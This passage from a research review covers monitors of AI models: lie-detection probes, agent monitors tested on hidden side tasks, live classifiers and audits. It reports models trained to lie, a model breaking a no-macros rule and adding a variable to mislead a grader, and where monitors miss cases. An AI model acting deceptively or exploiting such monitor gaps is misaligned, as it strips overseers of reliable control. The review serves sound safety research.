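An AUROC of 0.13 means that honest answers scored higher than lies in 87% of pairs, so the probe responded to something that went with lying in the training data and with honesty in the test. More flexible probes did not fix this. Averaged over the four parts and both depths, the probes trained on other data scored between 0.41 and 0.48. The probe in the last column has an advantage besides its training data, because it reads activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

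Some of the failures may come from wrong labels. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found labelling errors in the data on lies in harmful contexts. They also examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie. They found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, possibly because the models had only learned to give the denials they were trained on.

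To get better labels, the team trained 13 models that state a hidden belief or goal in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. Median balanced accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the lies the team had trained into the models. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

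### Training on a model's own lies

Probes may transfer poorly because off-policy examples teach them the wrong features. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in which models from eight families lied or told the truth themselves, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the original model.

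These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, so probes might behave differently, but neither on-policy data alone nor combining more kinds of lie solved the problem. Detectors mostly transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. Training on lies about being able to draw pictures with text characters helped detect deliberate chess mistakes, where the model also pretends to be incapable, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. About a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them, so some remaining errors may be in the labels.

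A detector trained on text from several models may also learn to recognise which model wrote the text instead of whether it is deceptive. This happened in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on numerical summaries of text to find models that underperform on purpose. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive text came from different models, but 2% when both came from the same model. A probe on activations could fail in the same way if one model wrote most of the lies in its training data.

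### A larger collection of falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome these problems with scale and variety. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of them honest and half deceptive. For about 76% of the transcripts, they took material from existing datasets and added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest reply. In most of these, the transcript itself shows whether the reply is false. They added off-policy examples to families that include text a model wrote spontaneously or under pressure, so that the label could not be predicted from who wrote the text.

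The data is mostly artificial, and nearly all of it is off-policy for the models tested. The team nevertheless used the probes to monitor complete agent runs in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent had instructions to complete a hidden task as well as the user's task. After each tool call, the team appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations twice, once with the answer "No." already filled in and once with "Yes.". The final score is the difference:

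$$s = f(\text{transcript},\ \text{“No.”}) - f(\text{transcript},\ \text{“Yes.”})$$

If the agent has begun the hidden task, "No." is a lie and $s$ should be high. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

The probes' main AUROCs are 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models monitoring the agents' actions as text. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the agent's context includes the instruction to pursue the hidden task, which the text monitors don't receive. The probes can't succeed merely by detecting that instruction, since steps before the hidden task begins count as negatives. However, if an agent developed a harmful goal without being told to, its context would contain no such instruction.

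Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. Each training set sampled equally from all 28 families, so the gain came from more examples of the same kinds. It is unclear why more data helped here but not in the study by Hopkins and colleagues. The two studies used different detectors, ranges of data and tests, and neither isolated the effect of who wrote the training text.

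The wording of the follow-up question also matters. On SHADE-Arena, changing the wording moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. Asking about "a hidden side task" usually worked best. On BashArena, where runs are long, this question raised AUROC by up to 0.12 over the more general question about unrequested actions. The main BashArena results use the more specific question, although someone monitoring a real agent would not know which specific question to ask.

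Even a setting in the chat template can affect probe performance. By default, the template for the Nemotron-3 models removes the agent's earlier reasoning from the transcript. When the team kept that reasoning, AUROC on the smallest Nemotron model dropped by 0.13 to 0.17, leaving it between 0.47 and 0.60. On the largest model, it changed by less than 0.02. Only 5.5% of the training examples contain reasoning, which may be one cause of the drop.

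The probes also worked on most of the models trained to lie. The team tested seven models from Cooney and colleagues and one of its own, training a separate probe for each. Five of the eight probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997, and the lowest AUROC, for a model trained to do badly at mathematics, was 0.63. But comparing the probabilities each model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes. The labels were also unusually clean, because the team kept only lies that the models' reasoning revealed and honest denials that their reasoning did not contradict.

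### High AUROC and poor detection

Agent probes look much less reliable at thresholds that produce few false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect false reports by agents and obtained an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught all 37 deceptive runs when they allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary turns. It caught 56.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%.

The explanation is in how AUROC adds up performance. If $\text{TPR}(u)$ is the share of positive cases caught at a false positive rate of $u$, then

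$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\, du$$

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so most of the score comes from thresholds that no one would use. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates below 2% and everything at higher rates still has an AUROC of 0.98.

How much a detector catches at 1% depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If the scores for harmless and harmful cases followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to catching about 71% at that rate. Real detectors can do much worse, as these results show:

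| Test | Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BashArena, Qwen3.5-397B | activation probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| BashArena, Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the actions | 0.976 | 35% |
| BashArena, Kimi K3 | activation probe | 0.991 | 92% |
| BashArena, Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 reading its own actions | 0.978 | 76% |
| BashArena, Kimi K3 | GPT-6.1 Sol reading the actions | 0.957 | none |
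| *AgentDecept* | linear probe | 0.979 | 19% |

The first two detectors differ by only 0.004 in AUROC, but one catches twice as many harmful steps as the other. GPT-6.1 Sol catches none because more than 1% of the harmless steps get the highest possible score, so any threshold that flags a harmful step also flags too many harmless ones. Some of these harmless steps got the highest score because the team gave it to any step on which the provider blocked the request.

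The probe's design can make a similar difference. On SHADE-Arena with Qwen3.5-397B, a probe that combines information across layers and tokens detected 73.0% of the positive steps at a 1% false positive rate, while a small neural network that reads a single token at each layer detected 21.8%. No design was best everywhere, and on the largest Nemotron model the simplest linear probes did best, at 45.6%.

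The 18.9% figure in *AgentDecept* is imprecise because it represents only seven of 37 deceptive runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 34%. The runs also came from Gemini models, and the team replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash to obtain activations. The probe therefore measures what GLM represents when it reads the transcript, which may not include what Gemini represented when it wrote the false report.

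The study also counts detections per run but false alarms per turn, which makes the probe look better. False alarms add up over the turns of a run, as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. If they were independent, a probe with a false alarm rate of 1% per turn would flag 15% of honest runs of 16 turns, the average length here, and almost half of honest runs of 66 steps, the average for Qwen3.5-397B on BashArena. Both figures would be lower if false alarms clustered in the same runs. A monitor also has several chances to catch a harmful run, so it can catch a larger share of harmful runs than of harmful steps.

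When misconduct is rare, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is part of a hidden task. If the detector catches 73% of these steps, it would raise about 14 false alarms for each correct one. If it catches 35%, it would raise about 29.

A threshold also has to work on data that wasn't used to set it. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on the harmless steps of the test runs, so the false positive rate is 1% by construction and could be higher on other data. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the threshold code of an earlier deception probe, which had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

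A fixed threshold can become unreliable when the type of lie changes. Moustafa and colleagues' linear probe, applied two-thirds of the way through the layers with a threshold of 0.5, caught 99% of the lies in which the model misdescribed itself but only 10% of the lies about the user's gender. It also caught 76% of the wrong answers in harmful contexts, but its AUROC there was 0.31. With an AUROC that low, the probe must have either flagged more than three-quarters of the honest answers too or ranked answers badly within the flagged and unflagged groups. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate on the same kind of input.

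## Reports from monitors running on live traffic

A developer can count how many alarms a monitor raises on live traffic, where most users mean no harm. Anthropic published such a count in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for a system that checks Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### A probe as the first of two stages

A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text of the prompt and reply together. The system then combines the two scores:

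$$z_{final} = 0.55\, z_{probe} + 0.45\, z_{classifier}$$

The second classifier can therefore overrule the first. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7.

Checking a reply as it appears makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning. Anthropic's team instead weights the loss at each token $t$ by the smoothed score $\bar z_t$ there:

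$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\ell$ is the usual loss for a probe. A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so rating the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange increases the loss sharply.

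The probe adds very little computation. The team estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, notes that a text monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of running that model.

The training exchanges were synthetic, so any use on real conversations tests transfer. In one test, the team applied a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The team limited the test data to 20,000 tokens of context, so the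 result doesn't cover the very long inputs on which some Gemini probes failed.

### A month of Claude traffic

Anthropic ran the two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

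| System | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | Live queries refused | Serious attacks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

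Two changes account for the large cost saving. The probe replaces the small text classifier, which made up about 77% of the older two-stage system's cost, at almost no cost of its own. It also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%. Multiplying 27.8 by 0.23 and then by 0.55 gives the published figure of 3.5.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic highlights the comparison with the 0.38% reported for its first system in 2025, but the team's own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the new one. The figures for the other systems come from their first week in use, so differences in traffic could explain some of these gaps.

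Nobody reported labelling the flagged queries, so the false positive rate is unknown. It can't exceed the 0.05% flag rate as long as the system flags harmful queries at least as often as harmless ones. That limit is far below the 1% false positive rate at which researchers scored the agent probes, but the tasks differ. Weapons are a narrow subject that most conversations never approach.

Evidence about missed attacks comes from the paid testers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found only one serious attack, meaning one that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. If attempts are treated as independent, one success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.03 per thousand, which includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. The final system may be the most robust of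 the four, but these counts don't establish it. For the older two-stage system, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed.

The team also found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, so a probe can pass every offline test and still fail in use.

### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) tests transfer from synthetic to real text more directly. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the team could not train on real customers' data. Goodfire, the vendor that built the system, wrote the report with Rakuten staff, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

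The system runs Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, alongside the model that answers users. A dictionary with 32,768 latents, trained on English and Japanese web text, encodes Llama's layer 12 activations. A classifier uses the latents to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them. The team trained this classifier on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

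On real messages, probes on latents kept their performance considerably better than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons for the difference. The shift from synthetic to real text may be larger than in earlier studies, the dictionary had fewer latents relative to the size of the activations, and the task was to label single tokens rather than whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama supports poorly. On English-only data from the training distribution, probes on latents had no advantage.

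The main alternative from outside interpretability was DeBERTa, a small text classifier fine-tuned on the same task. It matched the latent probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better on a looser measure, which counts an item as found if the detector marks at least half of its tokens. The looser measure is arguably closer to Rakuten's priority of not missing personal data altogether. Goodfire's case for probes is mainly that, once the extra model is running, a new probe takes almost no extra compute and doesn't affect existing ones.

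The system also cuts messages into overlapping pieces of 128 tokens, which avoids one known source of failure. Goodfire notes that activations grow with context length and that probes can have trouble generalising unless length is controlled. Names and phone numbers fit in such short pieces, but an attack spread over several messages would not. The results come from tests before launch, and the report gives no count of personal details missed since.

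### Disclosures by Google and OpenAI

Google has disclosed less about its live monitors. Kramár and colleagues published error rates for experimental probes on test data, but not for the Gemini monitors that their research informed.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers, alongside automated investigators that track models' reasoning, tool use and possible safety violations in real time. This is evidence that a second large developer considers such classifiers worth running, but it doesn't show how often they are right or whether they still work when the topic or format changes.

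### Monitors that turn activations into text

Probes detect only what they were trained to detect. Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it out. This would leave less for text monitors to check, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example.

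Anthropic described one such tool in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

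where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. This is the objective of a dictionary with a paragraph of text in place of the list of latents. Nothing in it requires the paragraph to be true or even readable. To make the text readable, the team first trains both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote of text passages, and then penalises the first copy for drifting too far in its wording. The finished tools explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

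Both training stages used what the team calls "pretraining-like text", not chats or agent transcripts. Applying the tool to a deployed model therefore involves the same change of topics and format as applying a dictionary trained on web text.

The team tried it on deployment data when testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being evaluated. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies, excluding tool calls, and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. Flags were more common on evaluations than on real user traffic or on internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rewriting the evaluations to be more realistic reduced the number of flags.

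The tool flagged 2 of the 50 Claude Code transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. That is a low false alarm rate for a rule that needs only one suspicious token in 50, though with so few transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The share of missed cases is unknown because nobody can directly observe what the model suspects.

The explanations also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims about the input, such as whether a passage mentions a particular king. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. These checks again used pretraining-like text, so they don't show how often the tool produces false details about a long agent run. They also cover only claims about the input, whereas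 a monitor depends on claims about what the model intends.

### Readings of agent transcripts in audits before release

Anthropic's audits of new models include a few cases of tool use. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question.

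The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead. The graph confirms where the answer came from but is weaker evidence for the team's interpretation.

The Claude Mythos Preview system card gives an example closer to misconduct. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of code shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one.

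The follow-up experiment used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a much simpler task. When asked for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward, the model almost always gave an even one. The team edited the explanation so that even numbers were penalised, converted the edit into a change in activations and applied it at one token. This produced more odd answers than a random change did. The result shows that such explanations can capture something that influences behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the reading of the Mythos transcript.

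The best-supported case involved ordinary conversation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five transcripts, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it. The team therefore suspected that some training examples had a translated prompt but an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples.

Anthropic also used a dictionary in the Mythos audit. It trained the dictionary on a version of the model that had already gone through post-training, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card. Training on that version avoids most of the weight changes that affected the swap tests, but the labels on its latents, which include "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", still need checking on agent transcripts.

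### Missed cases and selective publication

The alarm rate on live traffic is almost no guide to how many attacks a monitor misses. Suppose that in every million queries, ten are attacks and the monitor flags 490 harmless ones. It would flag 0.050% of traffic if it caught all ten attacks and 0.049% if it missed them all. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to label a sample of the traffic the monitor did not flag, and the sample would have to be very large because the attacks are so rare.

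A two-stage design adds to the problem because attacks the probe misses never reach the second classifier. In Anthropic's test, 94.5% of traffic got no second check.

Companies also choose what to publish. They have little reason to describe a monitor that failed, and a detailed list of missed attacks would help attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in its alignment tests. A revision six days after publication adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

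The published figures can't be used to rank the monitors because they measure different things. Anthropic counts refused queries about weapons, Goodfire counts personal details found, and the test of Claude Code transcripts counts conversations with at least one suspicious token. Each team also used private data, so outsiders can't run two monitors on the same inputs. A public collection such as WildChat, which Anthropic already uses to set thresholds, would let companies compare false alarms without sharing their users' conversations. It would not help much with missed attacks, because attacks are rare in ordinary chats and change as attackers adapt.

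## What testing an explanation on deployment-like data requires

A company that can't label its own traffic may still want to estimate a monitor's error rate there from the rate on reference text. Probability theory allows this within limits. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in the reference data and in deployment, and let $e(x)$ be the explanation's error on that input, which is never negative. If no input is more than $W$ times as common in deployment as in the reference data, then

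$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x) \;\le\; W\,\mathbb{E}_p[e]$$

With $W = 200$, an error of 0.1% on reference text could reach 20% in deployment, but only if every error falls on inputs that are 200 times as common there. The real figure is usually lower.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) calls a fixed limit on this ratio stringent and also uses a weaker condition, which limits only the average of the squared ratio over the reference data. If that average is at most $V^2$ and each error counts as 0 or 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

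$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] \le \sqrt{V^2\,\mathbb{E}_p[e]}$$

With $V^2 = 4$, an error of 0.1% can grow to at most 6.3%, even if a few rare inputs are 200 times as common in deployment. Both bounds assume that the error on any given input stays the same, so neither applies once the company changes the model's weights.

### Inputs that the reference data lacks

A control token that never occurs in the reference text has $p(x) = 0$, so no finite $W$ covers it, and the error on it could be anything. Long inputs cause a similar problem because the ratios for their parts multiply. If a conversation has ten independent parts and each is twice as common in deployment as in the reference text, the whole conversation is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common.

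The situation can be better for an explanation that uses only activations, because a new conversation may produce activations that web text also produces, and the reference score already includes the errors on those. The largest ratio for activations is never higher than the largest for inputs, and it may be much lower. But the ratio for activations is hard to estimate when the vectors have thousands of entries, and the extreme activations of some control tokens suggest that chat does produce activations that are rare in ordinary text.

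More reference data does not solve this problem. If some target inputs have no counterpart in the reference data, the target error may be impossible to estimate consistently without further assumptions, according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019). When the density ratio is bounded, however, an estimator fitted only on reference data can improve as quickly on the target data as on the reference data, according to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025).

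A monitor could decline to judge unfamiliar inputs, but *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves a limit on this too. Suppose a company wants to certify that a monitor judges at least a share $\beta$ of inputs, with an error of at most $\alpha$ on those it judges. If the reference data says nothing about a share $u$ of deployed inputs, no valid procedure can reliably issue that certificate when

$$u > 1 - (1-\alpha)\beta$$

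With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 90\%$, the limit is 14.5%. If 20% of inputs have no counterpart, a monitor that judges 90% of all inputs must judge at least half of the unfamiliar ones, or 10% of all inputs. It could be wrong on all of them, for an error rate of 10/90, or 11%, which exceeds the 5% allowed. The company then has to accept more refusals, tolerate more errors or collect data of the missing kind.

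### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Collecting deployment data avoids the need for $W$, but the number of trials limits how small a failure rate the test can rule out. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so a test with no failures gives a 95% upper confidence bound on $r$ of about $3/n$.

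| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The trials have to be independent. Three million tokens from 3,000 conversations may provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials, because errors within a conversation tend to occur together. Each error rate also needs its own sample. Three million harmless conversations can bound the false alarm rate but not the rate of missed attacks.

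Splitting the results into groups requires even more trials. With 20 combinations of format, length and topic, a bound of 1 in 1,000 for each takes 3,000 clean trials per group, or 60,000 in total. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs about 6,000, or 120,000 in total.

### A test protocol

The failures in earlier tests suggest the following procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of real inputs, or of the most realistic substitutes available.
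2. Keep the chat template and tool results in place, and have the model under study write its own replies.
3. Freeze the explanation, the labels on its latents and any threshold before scoring.
4. Report each format, length and topic separately.
5. Fit a second explanation on part of the sample and compare the two on the rest.
6. Repeat the test after every model update.

Saving time can unintentionally make a test unrealistic. For their probe tests, Smith and colleagues avoided jailbreaks that added too many tokens, because collecting the activations slowed their work. This was reasonable for a quick comparison of methods, but it left the effect of length untested.

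Separate results for each kind of input also let a company recalculate the average when its mix of traffic changes, for example after it launches an agent product. It doesn't need a new test as long as the error on each kind stays the same.

The refitted explanation helps to locate the cause of a low score. What to measure depends on the kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Score on deployed inputs | What the test needs | Refitted comparison |
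|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | loss increase and explained variance, with control tokens reported separately | no labels | the same dictionary trained further on deployed text |
| Label on a latent | how well it predicts where the latent is active | a judge, human or AI | a new label written from deployed passages |
| Probe | false positive and false negative rates | a correct label for each input | a probe trained on part of the sample |
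| Circuit | difference between its predictions and the model's | a corrupted version of each prompt | a circuit found on deployed prompts |

If the original probe does badly and the refitted one does well, the activations contain usable information that the original missed. If both do badly, the labels may be wrong, or the layer may not represent the property in a form the probe can detect. A refitted probe can also exploit shortcuts in the new sample, so its score is an optimistic estimate of how well a probe could do with better training data.

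Researchers often evaluate the labels on a dictionary's latents by picking latents at random and averaging how well the labels describe them. Smith and colleagues argue that this average barely drops when a few latents are active very often and hard to interpret, so they weight each latent by how often it is active. If researchers calculate those weights on deployed text, a latent that is rare on the web but active in every assistant reply counts heavily.

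A model update invalidates both the explanation and some of the data used to test it. The company can reuse the users' messages, but the new model has to write new replies, and labels that depended on the old replies no longer apply.

### Privacy, labels and cost

Real traffic contains personal information, so Rakuten had to train its detector on synthetic messages. A company can run the test on its own systems and publish only the error rates for each group. Deleting the text but keeping the activations protects privacy less than it may seem, because tools such as natural language autoencoders turn activations back into descriptions of their content.

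Errors in the labels limit how small an error rate a test can measure. If 1% of the labels are wrong and a probe disagrees with 1% of them, its true error rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million therefore requires extremely accurate labels as well as millions of inputs. Labelling three million inputs at 30 seconds each would take 25,000 hours.

A company can reduce the number of labels it needs by labeling every flagged input, sampling inputs that scored just below the threshold more heavily than the rest, and weighting each result to correct for the uneven sampling. This works well when missed cases score near the threshold, but it is much less useful when a probe scores them far below it, as the mean-pooled probes did on very long attacks.

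The compute needed depends mostly on input length. A thousand inputs of 900,000 tokens contain 900 million tokens, more than twice the 400 million that Kissane and colleagues used to train each of their Qwen dictionaries. Fine-tuning a dictionary for comparison can take much less compute, since a few million tokens were enough to repair two of the dictionaries in the swap tests.

### Judging tools by the task

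Researchers disagree about what such tests should aim to establish. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind wants to judge tools by whether they help with a concrete problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

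The team holds this view partly because of its own work on dictionaries. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, then found that it could not interpret the scores. A perfect reconstruction would be very useful, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a dictionary with a given error could be used for. The team learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. It thinks even ambitious attempts at reverse engineering should be judged by results on such tasks, not by approximation error.

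Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries did no better. Realistic inputs matter because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in deployment.

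Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers can fit a method too closely to a proxy task. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on a different distribution. This makes transfer part of the evaluation, though a method that succeeds on one task may still fail on the next.

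One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that focusing on near-term impact steers researchers away from deep scientific discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to predict, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work this way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce risk without a full theory of intelligence. The disagreement matters for deployment tests because a tool that works for unknown reasons needs a new test in every new setting, while a correct theory might predict where the tool will fail.

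### Proving a minimum level of performance

A proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the model on every input. They trained 151 tiny models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy what they attend to.

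The proofs assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always takes the most damaging value possible. One proof uses the model's structure to avoid checking all 16.8 million inputs. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, because if the model is right on the relevant simple sequences, it must be right on the more complex ones.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over models |
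|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation isn't perfectly faithful, and the proof must use a worst-case bound for whatever the explanation misses. More faithful explanations give tighter bounds, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations.

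These proofs guarantee average accuracy over a chosen distribution, so describing them as guarantees over all inputs, as people sometimes do, needs qualification. They assume the worst case only for the unexplained parts of the model. Gross and colleagues weight all sequences equally, so a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. If deployment made some sequences 22 times as common, the transfer bound on error would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The method extends easily to other distributions, but someone has to specify them, and nobody can specify the distribution of future conversations.

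The other difficulty is scale. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the model separately, each approximation had a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial. They suggest estimating the typical case heuristically instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

Other researchers prove narrower claims. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tested a model the size of GPT-2 small on closing quotations with the right kind of mark. A circuit with three connections gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The verification also covers every sufficiently small change to the circuit's final activations. To allow this, Somani removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced attention heads with short programs. The guarantee therefore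 applies to an altered model, and it does not extend to prompts outside the list, where there is a known counterexample. On a similar task with brackets, no circuit was exact until it included all 144 attention heads.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method of searching for circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs. The method depends on neural network verification software, which cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

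### Detecting unfamiliar processing

A third group of researchers want the monitor to detect when an explanation no longer applies. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it could predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The proposal is to find the usual explanation for the prediction on trusted data, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in each new case.

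This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary one abnormally. A person doesn't have to understand the explanation, as long as an algorithm can check whether it applies. The center's researchers don't expect to prove how a complex model produces its predictions, so they are trying to define a weaker kind of explanation based on heuristic reasoning. They admit there is a good chance that finding such explanations is impossible.

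Experiments use simpler substitutes for deployment data. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and an anomaly detector separated these cases from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.94. But all the normal prompts used the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by responding to the absence of "Alice".

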